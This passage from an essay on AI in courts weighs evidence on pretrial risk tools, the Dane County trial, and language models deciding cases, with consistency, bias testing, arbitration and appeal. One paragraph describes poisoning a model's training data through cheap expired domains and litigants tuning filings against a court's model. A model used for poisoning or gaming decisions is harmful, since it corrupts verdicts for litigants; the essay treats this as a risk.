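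| 360 people | 158 | 202 | 122 |
| 600 people | 221 | 379 | 59 |

Going from 150 people to 360 means about 1.7 unnecessary recommendations for each extra person correctly identified. Going from 360 to 600 means about 2.8. No amount of data can show which row is best, because that depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a new crime. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will be arrested again if released, and *ℓ* the cost of an unnecessary bail order, with the cost of a mistaken release set at 1. Release has an expected cost of *p* and bail has an expected cost of *ℓ*(1 − *p*), so bail is the better choice when

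*p* > *ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If an unnecessary bail order is only a third as bad as the other error, the threshold drops to 25%. Whoever fills in the grid makes this choice, even if no one states it as a number. The calculation also assumes that bail prevents the crime.

Fairness between groups involves another choice, between making a tool's flags equally reliable and making its error rates equal. Suppose that 20% of people in one group would be arrested again, and 40% in another. In each group, the tool flags half of those who would be arrested again, and half of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 12.5% of the people in the first group who would not be arrested again, and 33% in the second. An imperfect tool cannot in general achieve both kinds of fairness unless the groups have the same rearrest rate. A review of 11 studies found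 that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Few of the studies compared error rates.

### Whether algorithms beat judges

Researchers who compare judges with algorithms have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, did this using courts that assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour suggests what similar people jailed by the strict judge would have done.

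They found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed additional people across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so a risky defendant arrested for something minor, like breaking a window, had a good chance of release. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

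However, Kleinberg and colleagues built this algorithm for research, and it is more complex than the PSA. The result suggests that judges make avoidable errors in predicting risk, but it does not show that the tools courts use would avoid those errors, or that judges would follow better advice.

### The trial in Dane County

The randomised trial in Dane County, whose data Raji and Liu used in their simulations, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for every one. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. She had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and sometimes heard from lawyers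 about the defendant's job and family.

The interim data cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first case. The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares these decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including in cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation.

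| | PSA hidden from the judge | PSA shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time when she had not seen them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure as the rate at which judges with the PSA followed it. Showing her the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. She would have disagreed with it in about 30% of cases without seeing it, so if seeing the PSA never led her to reject a recommendation she would otherwise have followed, it changed her decision in a little under a fifth of those cases.

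Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation changed who got cash bail but had almost no effect on how many people got it. She ordered 705 signature bonds in the cases with the recommendation and 705 in the cases without it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, she ordered it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% when she saw it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, she ordered cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% when she saw it.

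Imai and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence of a difference by sex. In their counts, women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the PSA and 84% with it, while men received them in 74% of cases without it and 72% with it. They found no substantial effect of the PSA on racial differences.

### The judge alone, the PSA alone, or both

To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then offends, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because case numbers decided who was in which group, the share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be about the same in both. Each of these people got either a signature bond or unnecessary bail, so

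change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

and the right-hand side is observable. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 52.4% of people in the group without the PSA got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% with it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points. Mistaken signature bonds fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points.

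That difference could easily be due to chance. A simple 95% interval runs from nine points fewer errors to more than five points more, so the true effect could be a useful improvement or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the range, and found no significant change for missed court dates, new arrests or violent crime.

The PSA did not decide any cases on its own in the trial, so the researchers could compare it with the judge only by calculating the best and worst results it could have had. Even so, the PSA would clearly have ordered unnecessary bail more often. A fuller version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reports how the comparison depends on *ℓ*, the weight given to an unnecessary bail order relative to a mistaken release. The judge did better than the PSA when *ℓ* was at least 1.63 for missed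 court dates and at least 0.35 for violent crime. At lower values the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the PSA at any value from 0.01 to 100.

Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail would set *ℓ* at 0.1, where the result is unclear. The comparison for violent crime is also a little unfair to the PSA, because a decision-maker can do well on this measure by ordering less bail, even if she predicts violence poorly. Only about 6% of these defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, while the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% and the judge ordered it for 25%. With both errors weighted equally, giving everyone a signature bond would therefore have done better than either.

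The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. They told it to choose bail if the risks were "too high" but did not define this, so the model had to set its own threshold, whereas local officials set the PSA's. Newer models might predict better, but they would still have to set a threshold if given the same prompt. The test does not show whether a judge would have followed Llama 3, because no judge saw its answers.

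Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. Their best rule was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This rule would reduce errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Why the outcomes did not change

The 1,891 people account for about 40% of the trial's cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They describe the decision-makers as several commissioners (judicial officers who handle first hearings), whereas Raji and Liu describe a single judge in the interim data.

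In the final results, the commissioner's decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when she did not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

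Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high and low risks well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

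If that estimate is right, the trial had little chance of finding a benefit in these outcomes. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA led to cash bail for 13 more in every 100. If 5% of those 13 changed their behaviour, the offence rate would drop by less than one percentage point. The trial would have had the same problem even if the PSA's predictions had been perfect. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and then offends, so better classification would not necessarily mean less crime.

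The county ended randomization four years before the final report. In a memo titled *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Using the PSA in every case could have shown whether commissioners then follow it more, as Raji and Liu suggest they might, but it also removed the comparison group needed for a reliable answer.

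### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study of it by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that judges often departed from its advice. Age, employment, marital status and race helped to predict these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while black offenders got longer ones.

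Some of these departures may be reasonable, since a judge may think young offenders are less to blame even if their youth raises their risk scores. Race is much harder to defend as a reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against people outside the judge's own group may explain the longer sentences. So letting judges override the recommendation can allow both mercy and prejudice to affect the sentence.

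Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people who seemed more dangerous than their scores indicated, the increase in reoffending would be larger than estimated.

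The tool's influence faded over time in Virginia, whereas it should have grown if judges were becoming dependent on the tool. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies was more encouraging, associating risk tools with 37% lower odds of incarceration. At that rate, a court that had jailed 40% of defendants would jail about 30%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the null result from Dane County's randomised trial probably deserves more weight.

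### Eight judges thinking aloud

Yacoby and colleagues asked eight sitting judges in two states, all from districts that used the PSA, to think aloud while they decided invented bail cases. After each decision, the researchers showed the judge a counterfactual explanation, which lists small changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. For example, it might show that one more missed court date would have led to stricter conditions. The idea was that a judge would trust a recommendation less if a trivial change could reverse it.

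At first the judges thought the defendant's record had really changed. One saw "less restrictive" and "more restrictive" changes side by side and asked which described the man before him. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. The second group of four judges had extra training, and nearly all could explain the idea correctly, but their decisions did not change either.

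Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may be the cause. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but do not ask what they would do with a defendant who had a different past. One judge saw a use for the explanations. If an old missed court date had decided the recommendation, he might ask the lawyers in a hearing what had happened, and give the missed date less weight if the defendant had since had treatment.

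A court could instead print a warning on the sheet about the tool's limits. But a general warning that the tool makes mistakes doesn't help the judge tell which recommendations are wrong, so she may trust all of them a little less, including the correct ones. A warning about a particular kind of case would be more useful. One of the eight judges considered the PSA "totally not valid for domestic violence cases", and a court with good records could check whether that judge was right.

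### Why judges override so often

Laboratory experiments give reason to worry that people accept machine output too easily, yet the judge in Dane County rejected about a quarter of the recommendations she saw. She may have been right to be sceptical of a weak tool, but if she could tell good recommendations from bad ones, her decisions should have improved when she had the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that she overrode it correctly, either when it recommended bail or when it recommended release. Judges also seldom find out what released defendants go on to do, so they have little chance to learn when the tool is wrong.

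Expertise seems to explain some overrides. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial.

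Incentives might also influence judges' overrides. A released defendant who commits a violent crime may end up in the news, while nobody notices a jailed defendant who would have caused no trouble. If judges override recommendations to protect themselves, most overrides should be harsher. Yacoby and colleagues cite several studies in which judges frequently rejected recommendations to release people. In Dane County, however, 162 of the 232 overrides were more lenient than the PSA. Judges can also face official pressure to follow the PSA. One of the eight interviewed judges had been asked to follow it so that researchers could evaluate it, although Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* stresses that commissioners there are free to disregard it.

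Selective deference fits the evidence best. One judge told Yacoby and colleagues that he or she accepted the PSA's recommendation when it was at either extreme and looked at the details when it was in the middle. Another followed it, for consistency, if it was close to his or her own view. Judges who behave like this will override many recommendations when they feel strongly about a case, but follow the tool when they have no firm opinion. People in laboratory experiments often have little other information, which may be why a machine's answer influences them more. Even so, in the reoffending experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

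Judges who often override recommendations may still rely on them too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of over-reliance in the research so far, but a judge can reject a quarter of all recommendations and still accept wrong ones among the rest. In the interim data from Dane County, the PSA changed some decisions without a measurable gain in accuracy, so some of the changes may well have replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

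This probably happens most in close cases. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée, had other charges pending and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. The interviewed judge thought the PSA was worthless in domestic violence cases like this one. To find out whether its commissioners rely on the PSA too much, the county would have to ask them how sure they are before they see the recommendation, and then check how often the PSA is right when they are unsure.

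## Letting the machine decide the case

The officials in Dane County could reject the PSA's recommendation, and often did. If software decided cases itself, nobody could stop its errors before they affected the parties, so a court would first need to know how the software's decisions differ from a judge's. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) studied this by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment.

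### The war-crimes appeal

In that earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs were fictitious and dealt with one issue of law that was easy to understand. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the precedent supplied agreed or conflicted with the lower court's ruling. The defendant's portrayal had no legal bearing on the issue.

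In an experiment with judges, the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment with students and got the opposite result. GPT-4o decided like the students.

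| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detectable | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detectable |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None |

With only 15 or 16 judges per defendant, a gap of 45 points has a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 75 points, and the precedent could have shifted decisions by 30 points without the difference being statistically significant. A strong effect of precedent is still unlikely, given the results of a larger study. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a version of the case to 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect any effect of precedent, although one of the three precedents strongly favoured the defendant.

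Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. In one, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o's answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this formalism (deciding by legal rules alone) is deeply embedded in the model's architecture.

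A few failed prompts do not show that prompting cannot overcome a model's formalism, and later evidence suggests that it can. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with lay people, lawyers and judges in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. They did not balance law and justice as people do. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

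Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents had little effect, which seems to conflict with the result of the war-crimes appeal. The short cases they used may have stated the rule so clearly that a precedent added nothing, while the appeal depended on a question that was still open to argument.

### A car accident in two states

Posner has since tested AI on a case in which the law is more definite. The case comes from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), in which 61 federal judges decided a fictitious dispute over a car accident with connections to Kansas and Nebraska. The judges first had to work out which state's law applied. Some had to use an older rule, under which a single fact, the place of the accident, determines the governing law. The rest had to use a modern standard, under which the judge weighs several facts to find the state with the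 "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a summary of the work, adds that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the older rule instead. An earlier draft (Klerman and Spamann, 2021) reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages.

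AI models applied the law with complete consistency and no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. They did equally well under the rule and the standard. The human judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not significant.

Getting one case right in 50 runs out of 50 shows that a model's answer is stable, but a court would want to know how it does in 50 different cases. The task was also narrow, because choosing between the laws of two states tests only a small part of what deciding a case requires. When the models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* had to write a whole judgment for the Polish procurement exam, the examiners found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure, and said that one of the judgments would be "disqualified outright".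 Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may well pass.

### A better judge or a worse one?

The first version of *Judge AI* leaves open whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. In his lecture, Posner suggested that GPT-4o's strictness may be a weakness. He said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

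The comparison with students is not a strong argument. Students would make poor judges for many reasons unrelated to precedent. For example, they have never run a hearing or had to decide which of two witnesses to believe. GPT-4o may treat precedent as students do, but that does not show that this trait is what makes students unqualified.

It is also hard to see wisdom in how the judges decided the war-crimes appeal. The legal issue was the same for both defendants, and the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. A judge who believes character should count can say so, and an appeal court can then consider whether she is right. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy "bias". The effect also does not seem to be a settled habit of experienced judges, since Klerman and Spamann (2022) found no evidence of it in the car accident case.

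In the judges' defence, those who awarded full compensation despite the damages cap may have thought it unfair to leave an injured person partly unpaid, whichever party was more likeable. They may equally have misread the law, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The claim that GPT-4o was more accurate has problems too. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a competent judge might have had good reasons to set it aside. The experiment measures whether a precedent changes the result, without establishing which result is correct, so a decision-maker who followed every precedent blindly would look the most law-abiding. The car accident case supports the claim better, because there the law pointed to a particular answer and some judges missed it.

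Katz and Zamir studied the tension between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case, which makes their results more worrying than those of either of Posner's experiments. Suppose the cardholder files her answer to the debt claim a day late because she was in hospital, and the court's rules let a judge excuse a late answer for good reason. A decision-maker who looks only at the deadline will enter a default judgment against her. This would be both unkind and legally wrong, because the discretion to excuse her is part of the law.

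Courts could respond by removing such discretion from the rules, which would make the rules easier to automate. In an article discussed on the review site Jotwell, Re and Solow-Niederman argue that the law's values evolve along with its technology. They contrast "equitable justice", in which judges use discretion in individual cases, with "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures. If machines are good only at codified justice, their success might come to seem like a reason to have less equitable justice.

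### How consistent are machine decisions?

Katz and Zamir found far less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's. This is one of the best arguments for machine decisions, since two people who did the same thing should not get very different sentences just because they had different judges.

However, researchers sometimes mistake consistency for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from several models with the judges' average sentence. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and the paper presents this as evidence that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately.

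A model can be closer than judges to the average sentence without being closer to the right one. Suppose five judges give the same burglar 24, 36, 36, 48 and 66 months. The average is 42 months, and the judges differ from it by 12 months on average. A model that recommends 50 months is only 8 months away, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. But if the right sentence is 30 months, the model is wrong by 20 months and the judges by an average of 14.4. Nobody knows the right sentence, so being close to the average proves little about accuracy.

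Models can also give consistent answers that differ from one model to another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than deciding cases, and one of the researchers works for a legal AI company. Still, a court that bought a model to decide contract cases might also be choosing a philosophy of contract, probably without debating it.

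A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. Jonathan Choi found this when he put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 different phrasings each. *LLMs in Court*, which compares GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard legal tests, likewise finds that minor changes to a prompt can materially affect a model's legal conclusions. So despite the low variation that Katz and Zamir found, two people with the same case may get different results because they describe it in different words. This could favor the debt buyer, whose lawyers have written thousands of complaints and can learn which phrasing works, over the cardholder, who writes only one answer.

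The order and quality of the arguments may also matter. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that gives a model the facts of a case, then each party's arguments in turn, written by other models. Replacing one side's advocate with a stronger model would show how far a better brief can sway the result. Each case should also be run with the arguments in reverse order, since an advantage from going first could otherwise be mistaken for a good argument. Human judges are an imperfect standard here too, since Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, cite research in which the order of the evidence influenced legal professionals, including judges.

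### Testing for bias

To test whether a name that suggests race or sex affects a machine's decision, a researcher can change only the name and compare the results. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) applies this method to Chinese cases, varying a wide range of details that should make no difference, including the presiding judge's religion and savings. Sierra Liu (2026), of Millburn High School in New Jersey, tested five models on sentencing, varying the victim's details and the prestige of a person's job, employer or qualifications. The models did modestly better than human benchmarks, but unfair differences could remain.

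A bias test needs many runs because a model may answer differently each time. Suppose the sentences it gives for the same facts have a standard deviation of 6 months. If a researcher runs the case *n* times with each of two names, the standard error of the difference between the average sentences is

6 × √(2/*n*)

For an observed gap of one month to be significant at the usual 95% level, it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which takes about 277 runs per name. This is easy with a model but impossible with a judge, who would recognise the case by the second hearing. A court could therefore learn much more about a machine's biases than about those of its judges.

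It would have a strong reason to find out, because small biases add up. If a model sentences 10,000 people a year and makes half of the sentences one month too long, those defendants will together spend about 417 extra years in prison.

These tests, like the name test on the Los Angeles debt software, cover only the details that someone thought to change.

### Why a model's errors repeat

Suppose a model wrongly treats any payment on an account as proof that the account holder made it. The cardholder loses, even though she says that her former partner made the payment. Everyone else whose partner, parent or flatmate paid also loses in every court that uses the model, whereas at least some human judges would ask who paid.

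Running the model several times does not help with this kind of error. Imagine two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. The first makes random slips, so that each run has its own 10% chance of a wrong answer. If the court runs it five times and takes the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least three runs do:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

After five runs, the first model's error rate falls from 10% to about 0.9%. The second model's rate stays at 10% because it misunderstands one kind of case, which makes up 10% of the total, and gets it wrong in every run. The less random variation a model has, the more its errors resemble those of the second model, so the same people lose every time, even though consistency is usually a virtue.

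A court could instead compare the answers of two different models and send the case to a judge when they disagree. This would catch errors that only one of them makes. But if the models disagreed as much as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did on breaking contracts, almost every case would go to the judge.

Frequent litigants could also exploit a predictable decision-maker. A debt buyer with access to the court's model could test 20 versions of a complaint and file the one that wins most often. Someone could also try to influence the model before it reaches the court. At an event covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a speaker described Google research in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data. Nobody seems to have done this to win a lawsuit, but one planted falsehood could affect every case where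 it was relevant.

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, rejects the idea that biased humans and biased machines are equally problematic, because machine errors are hard to detect and AI can magnify risks in a way that human decisions do not. How hard the errors are to detect depends on whether the court tests its model. A court that never does may miss an error for years, but with regular testing it could find some errors faster than it would find them in its judges' decisions.

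### Arbitration and small claims

Machine decisions may arrive first in arbitration, where parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe their product Arbitrus, which they say performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling Arbitrus, so these claims need independent testing. The fee also makes it useless for a $3,000 debt. They expect private AI arbitration to compete with public courts and gradually make them less important.

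The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform. Posner thinks such systems are faster and much cheaper, and that AI could be adopted in private disputes before it is in courts. The natural place to start is with disputes that the parties are content to have decided on documents alone, because nobody has to judge a witness. A human arbitrator could review each decision before it becomes final, but she may correct little because, as for a judge with a finished draft, approving it would be far less work than writing a different one.

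Small money claims are the other common proposal. According to the Law Gazette, the British judges in the focus groups were sceptical about AI making judicial decisions, except in these claims. The stakes are low, the cases are repetitive, and a judge who spends a day on a $3,000 claim costs the public more than the claim is worth.

But the size of a claim is a poor guide to how easy it is to decide. Deciding whether the cardholder opened the account is as hard when $3,000 is at stake as when $3 million is, and in the smaller case she is less likely to have a lawyer who can explain what the machine got wrong. Choosing cases by what is in dispute would make more sense. A machine could decide whether a claim arrived within four years when both sides agree on the dates, and pass the case to a judge as soon as one of them disputes a fact.

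### What an appeal can repair

Proposals for machine decisions often include a right to a human decision afterwards. This can be an appeal, which usually leaves findings of fact alone, or a rehearing, which starts the case again. If a machine has wrongly found that the cardholder made the payment, she needs a rehearing so that a judge can hear from the former partner.

Either remedy helps only the people who use it. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 debt claims and wrongly orders 400 people to pay. In Los Angeles, 6% of people sued over a debt respond to the suit. If the same share of those 400 asked for a rehearing and the judge corrected every mistake, 24 people would get the right result and 376 would still have to pay. A court could reach more of them by having judges rehear a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone had complained.

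The judge at a rehearing should preferably make her own decision before seeing the machine's, because a formal decision might well influence her more than a rating influenced people in the guilt experiments. A second hearing by the same model would mostly reproduce the first result.

Posner adds that appeals are difficult because the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. This is true, but research in his own field has shown the same of judges. In the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character strongly affected the results, but the written reasons did not mention it. An appeal court cannot find out what the judge would have decided about a less likeable defendant. With a machine, it could change that one detail, run the case again and compare the decisions, provided the court had kept the exact model and prompt.

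Good records would also let a court correct many cases at once. If the cardholder wins her rehearing because the machine misinterpreted the payment, the court could search for every case in which someone else may have paid and reopen all of them, including those of people who never complained. By then, some of these people would have paid debts they did not owe. The court would also need legal authority to reopen final judgments.

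Arbitration offers much less protection. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a US court can set aside an arbitrator's decision for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. If courts treat a machine's award the same way, a mistake about who made a payment would stand even if it was obvious, unless the arbitration agreement provided for a human rehearing.

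## How the automated stage affects perceived fairness

Even if a machine decided debt claims more accurately than a judge, the people who lost would still have to accept its decisions. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research in legal psychology suggesting that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. People are more likely to consider a procedure fair if they can tell their side and the decision-maker openly gives reasons. A cardholder may therefore be more willing to pay a debt she disputes if a judge has heard her and explained why she lost. Being heard may also matter to her whatever the result, because it treats her as someone with a view of her own.

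### Which stages people would automate

In May and June 2021, researchers asked 269 people in Lithuania about the four stages of the automation scheme: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. For each stage, respondents used a five-step scale, from manual to fully automated, to choose the level they thought most likely to produce a fair verdict.

For acquiring information, 40.15% of respondents chose the intermediate level of automation. For the other three stages, only 16.85% to 21.19% did, and the most common answer was a low level. The answers for those three stages did not differ significantly, and respondents were about as wary of software that interprets a case as of software that decides it. Human-factors researchers have proposed a critical boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, but these respondents seem to have placed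 it one stage earlier, between acquiring information and analysing it.

Lawyers differed significantly from other respondents only on implementation, which includes writing the verdict. They wanted about 0.29 steps less automation on the scale for this stage. The researchers suggest that lawyers may know from experience that it needs a human, or may want to protect their livelihood. Lawyers may also see writing as part of deciding, as one of the British judges did.

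The questionnaire described the information a judge needs as legislation, similar cases and legal arguments. Gathering these is legal research rather than fact-finding, so the result does not show that people would want software to gather the evidence on who opened the cardholder's account. The researchers think respondents may have been comfortable with automated searching because they use search engines every day. Respondents may also have worried that a judge who has already formed an opinion will look only for material that supports it.

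The researchers conclude that judges who want to keep public support could use technology more freely in the early stages. This may work for public opinion, but it would be risky to assume that those stages are also safer to automate. The stage that respondents were most willing to automate is where a controlling case can be missed, which is one of the hardest errors for a judge to notice.

The survey measured beliefs and did not test which level of automation produces fairer verdicts. Respondents came from a legal news site, universities, Facebook groups and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent Lithuania. Only two had been in court as judges. Lithuanian judges did not use AI directly at the time, and ChatGPT did not yet exist, so few respondents could have seen software write a plausible judgment. Their views on drafting may well have changed since.

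### A hearing before a machine

Other experiments keep the case the same and vary who decides it. Chen and colleagues told participants in the United States about John Smith, who loses in every version. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, he is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, jailed until his trial or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

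They gave the algorithm 0.47 points less than the human. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that was easy to follow. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, found a gap of 0.58 points and nearly the same two benefits. Its regression estimates imply these average ratings:

| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
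|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Participants evidently did not regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. But an algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower than a human who did not. To catch up with a human who offered neither a hearing nor clear reasoning, the algorithm needed both:

0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582, compared with a gap of 0.578

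Chen and colleagues use the term "algorithmic offsetting" for the idea that a hearing and an explanation can make up for the lower perceived fairness of an AI judge. If the human judge also offers both, most or all of the fairness gap returns. Offsetting therefore makes most sense where courts now offer very little, as in a default judgment against someone who never sees the judge.

Courts could not easily reproduce the computer hearing and easy-to-follow reasoning that participants read about. In the story, John spoke to a computer, which let the algorithm evaluate his "credibility and emotions". Research on lie detection gives little reason to think current software can do this well. The easy-to-follow reasoning was a flowchart that anyone could rerun with different facts. A language model can write clear reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced its decision. Chen and colleagues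 warn that a court could make people feel fairly treated by giving them long hearings that never change the result, or explanations that are soothing but untrue.

The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs about the decision-maker contributed to the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of it and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the algorithm did not understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. The researchers infer that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as machines become more accurate.

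This is plausible, but the analysis relies on strong assumptions that the researchers say they cannot verify. Participants also rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so some may have lowered their estimates of the algorithm's accuracy to match their fairness ratings. They had already read that the algorithm was highly accurate, and if that did not convince them, a court's published error rates might not either.

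### When a person signs off

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested arrangements between the two extremes. Their 1,598 US participants read about decisions outside the courts: where police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant saw one way of dividing the work between a human and an algorithm in all three settings and rated it from 1 to 7.

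| Who does the work | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An algorithm, and a human who always does her own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
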